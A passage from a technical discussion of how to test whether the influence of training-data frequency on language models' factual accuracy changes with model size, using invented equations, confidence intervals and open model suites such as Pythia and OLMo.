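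The multiple-choice experiment has the same limitation. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that a keyword search ranked as most relevant to the questions. On MMLU, the smaller model's score fell by 14 points and the larger one's by 38. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the drops were 42 and 30 points. Scores fell in every case, but these results can't establish how the strength of the effect depends on model size.

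### An invented example of an interaction

As an invented example of an interaction between frequency and model size, suppose that accuracy on factual questions depends on n, the number of relevant documents, and s, the number of tenfold increases in size above 100 million parameters. The example expresses accuracy, p, in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50% accuracy and has no upper or lower limit.

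In a constant-effect equation, frequency matters equally at every size:

log-odds = −4 + log₁₀(n) + 0.5 × s

In a shrinking-effect equation, larger models depend less on frequency:

log-odds = −4 + log₁₀(n) + 1.0 × s − 0.2 × s × log₁₀(n)

The last term is the interaction. The two equations give these accuracies:

| Parameters | Constant effect, 10 documents | Constant effect, 10,000 documents | Shrinking effect, 10 documents | Shrinking effect, 10,000 documents |
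|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 8% | 62% | 10% | 55% |
| 10 billion | 12% | 73% | 20% | 60% |
| 100 billion | 18% | 82% | 35% | 65% |

At 100 billion parameters, the two equations' predictions differ by 17 points for both rare and common facts. Someone testing them on a series of models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters would have to tell them apart from differences of 2 and 7 points.

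Suppose that the shrinking-effect equation is true, and that a researcher tests both of these small models on 100 questions about rare facts and 100 about common ones. The difference in log-odds between common and rare facts measures the frequency effect. From the smaller model to the larger one, this difference should fall by 0.6. With k questions, the standard error of each measured log-odds is approximately

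√(1 / (k × p × (1 − p)))

Combining the four groups gives a standard error of about 0.64 for the change, which is larger than the change itself, so the researcher could easily find no interaction. Over half of the variance comes from the smallest model's rare facts, on which it gets only about five answers right. If the ladder instead reached 100 billion parameters, the expected change would be 1.8 and the standard error about 0.59, so the interaction would probably be clear.

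Asking 1,000 questions per group would reduce the standard error on the short ladder to about 0.2, but it would not remove the differences between training runs. Magnusson and colleagues found a standard deviation of up to 2 points between runs of the same 1-billion-parameter model, as large as the difference between 8% and 10% in the example. Averaging out these differences requires several runs at each size, which is expensive.

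The choice of facts also matters. For facts with about 316 relevant documents, the two equations give the same accuracy at every model size, so a test limited to these moderately common facts could not distinguish between the equations.

The scale of measurement can also make the effect of frequency appear to depend on model size. In the constant-effect equation, the gap between common and rare facts is 3 on the log-odds scale at every size. In percentage points, it grows from 45 at 100 million parameters to 64 at 100 billion. A researcher who reports that frequency matters more in larger models should therefore state the scale of measurement.

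### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A statistical test may find no significant effect of model size only because it was too imprecise to detect one. An example is the equation for the timing of induction heads, the mechanism that copies from earlier in a text. In its full version, the number of updates before they form is proportional to M^δ, where M is the model size. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* estimates δ at −0.0027 and concludes that the timing is independent of model size, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.130 to 0.125.

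A tenfold increase in size multiplies the number of updates by 10^δ. At the two ends of the interval, this is

10^(−0.130) = 0.74 and 10^0.125 = 1.33

The data are therefore consistent with anything from 26% fewer updates to 33% more for each tenfold increase in model size. Over the whole range of models, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of updates could almost halve or almost double.

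An equivalence bound makes a claim of "no effect" testable. Researchers set the bound before the experiment, at the largest effect they would consider too small to matter. They can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that bound. The usual test uses a 90% interval, so the 95% interval here is slightly stricter.

Suppose a change of less than a factor of 1.5 for a tenfold increase in size is small enough to ignore. The bounds on δ are then ±0.176, and the interval lies within them. If only changes of less than a factor of 1.25 are small enough to ignore, the bounds are ±0.097, and the interval extends beyond both. The same estimate therefore supports the claim that size has little effect under the looser standard but not under the stricter one. This is only an illustration, because a real test would require choosing the bounds before seeing the data.

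The answer can also depend on how researchers detect induction heads. The result above uses the strength of the attention pattern. When the study instead used the average rank that a model gave to the token it should copy, the interval for δ was −0.068 to 0.327. The effect was again not significant, but the upper end would mean that a model ten times as large needs about 2.1 times as many updates, so this measure does not support the claim that the number of updates is independent of size, even by the looser standard.

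### Predicting the larger model first

An equation with enough adjustable terms can fit almost any set of results from a few model sizes. To test the equation, researchers should leave the largest model out of the fit and record a prediction for it, with a margin of error, before measuring it. In the invented example, they could fit the models up to 10 billion parameters and predict the accuracy of the one with 100 billion. An accuracy near 35% on rare facts and 65% on common ones would count against a constant effect.

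Testing an equation on models left out at random is less demanding than testing it on models larger than those used to fit it. The equation for induction heads was tested in the less demanding way, leaving out each model once, whatever its size. A better test of whether the equation extends to larger models would be to fit it only to models with up to 1 billion parameters, then use it to predict results for the Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion.

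Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several model sizes and extrapolating them to 1 billion parameters. For the same computing power, none was better for choosing between text collections than ranking the collections at one small size. But ranking can't predict how large an effect will be, so a test of a slope or threshold still needs an equation.

### Open models for these tests

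*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that the information available about a model determines what researchers can infer from it. To repeat part of a training run, researchers need the training text, its order, checkpoints, and the optimiser's state.

Pythia comes closest to meeting all these requirements over a wide range of sizes. Biderman and colleagues trained all eight sizes on the same text in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each model, including ten from the first 512 steps. The main weakness is that they trained each size only once on each version of the data.

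van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across most runs, but two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, and both had sudden jumps in the loss. A ladder with one run per size would have a one-in-five chance of including one of them at its top, which could create a false trend. Models of the same size also often disagreed about individual questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, different runs scored about 0.5 at the end of training. A single run is therefore particularly unreliable for showing which facts a given size can learn.

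The OLMo models offer more training and larger sizes. *OLMo* (2024) describes the release of the first models with their training text, tools for reproducing its order, and more than 500 checkpoints. However, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the first comes after about 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed. OLMo 2 models range from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. According to Ai2 (2025), the institute that develops OLMo, the next generation has models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on a public collection of 5.9 trillion tokens.

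| Models | Sizes | Useful for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | Comparing sizes and early training | One run per size on each version of the data |
| PolyPythias | 14 million to 410 million | Measuring differences between runs | No large models |
| DataDecide | 4 million to 1 billion | Comparing 25 text collections | Amount of text grows with size |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion to 32 billion | Repeating parts of training in larger models | Misses the earliest training |
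| Hubble | 1 billion and 8 billion | Separating model size from amount of text | Only two sizes |

Other public models lack some of what these tests need. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the training data differ slightly within the GPT-Neo family, that some BLOOM models have only three partially trained checkpoints, and that Cerebras-GPT has none. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a much newer release that includes public training data and major intermediate checkpoints but only two final models.

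Researchers can fill some of these gaps themselves. Nadkarni and colleagues retrained the smaller OLMo 2 model from scratch for 10,000 steps and saved it every 500 steps. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) trained small GPT-2 models and saved the first checkpoint after 500,000 tokens. Each run took about 70 hours on one graphics processor. Combining several experiments in one training run saves more computing time, and *Train Once, Answer All* proposes doing this after testing whether the experiments would affect one another.

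### Errors that a size ladder can still contain

Stopping training too early can hide an effect. Biderman and colleagues measured accuracy on arithmetic and trivia questions throughout the training of the Pythia models. Accuracy correlated with frequency only after 65,000 of the 143,000 steps, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Stopping early can also make an ability look permanent when longer training would remove it, as Singh and colleagues found with in-context learning.

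Biderman and colleagues call the correlation an emergent property of larger models. But the smaller models rarely answered correctly, and accuracy near zero can hide a frequency effect. If the constant in the invented constant-effect equation were −8 instead of −4, the model with 100 million parameters would score 0.1% on rare facts and 1.8% on common ones. The frequency effect would be just as strong on the log-odds scale, but a small test would probably not detect it. Accuracy near 100% can hide an effect in the same way.

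Leaving out models that score near the minimum avoids misleading comparisons but narrows the range of model sizes. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) excluded Pythia models with fewer than 410 million parameters because they performed poorly, so the largest remaining model was about 30 times the size of the smallest. Another option is to keep the small models and measure the probability they assign to the correct answer. For several standard tests, Magnusson and colleagues could use measures of this kind to predict the better training-data collection more than 80% of the time, with 0.01% of the computing power of the large models.

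A ladder can also confuse the effect of size with that of additional text. In DataDecide, every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest processed about 250 times as much text as the smallest. Suppose that the constant-effect equation is true and the number of relevant documents grows tenfold with each tenfold increase in size. Accuracy would then follow

log-odds = −4 + log₁₀(n₀) + 1.5 × s

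where n₀ is the number of documents at 100 million parameters. The effect of size would appear to be 1.5 instead of 0.5, although two-thirds of it came from extra exposures. The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues avoid this by combining each model size with both amounts of text. Their random numbers of copies also prevent easy texts from systematically being the most repeated ones.

Synthetic tasks can mislead even on a well-designed ladder of model sizes, because they leave out other ways a model could reach an answer. When Nadkarni and colleagues removed the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. They suggest that the models may have used earlier documents or connected the two names through other facts. Removing every document in the stretch of training data that mentioned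 either name stopped the learning completely, but this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with at most 5% in the narrower test.

An invented biography has few or no such connections to other text. It is useful for measuring how many exposures a model needs when a fact has no other support, but a real fact may need fewer direct mentions. If larger models are also better at combining related facts, the number of mentions needed could fall faster with model size for real facts than for invented ones. Researchers should therefore pair a ladder for invented facts with interventions on real ones before using its threshold to predict what a larger model will know.
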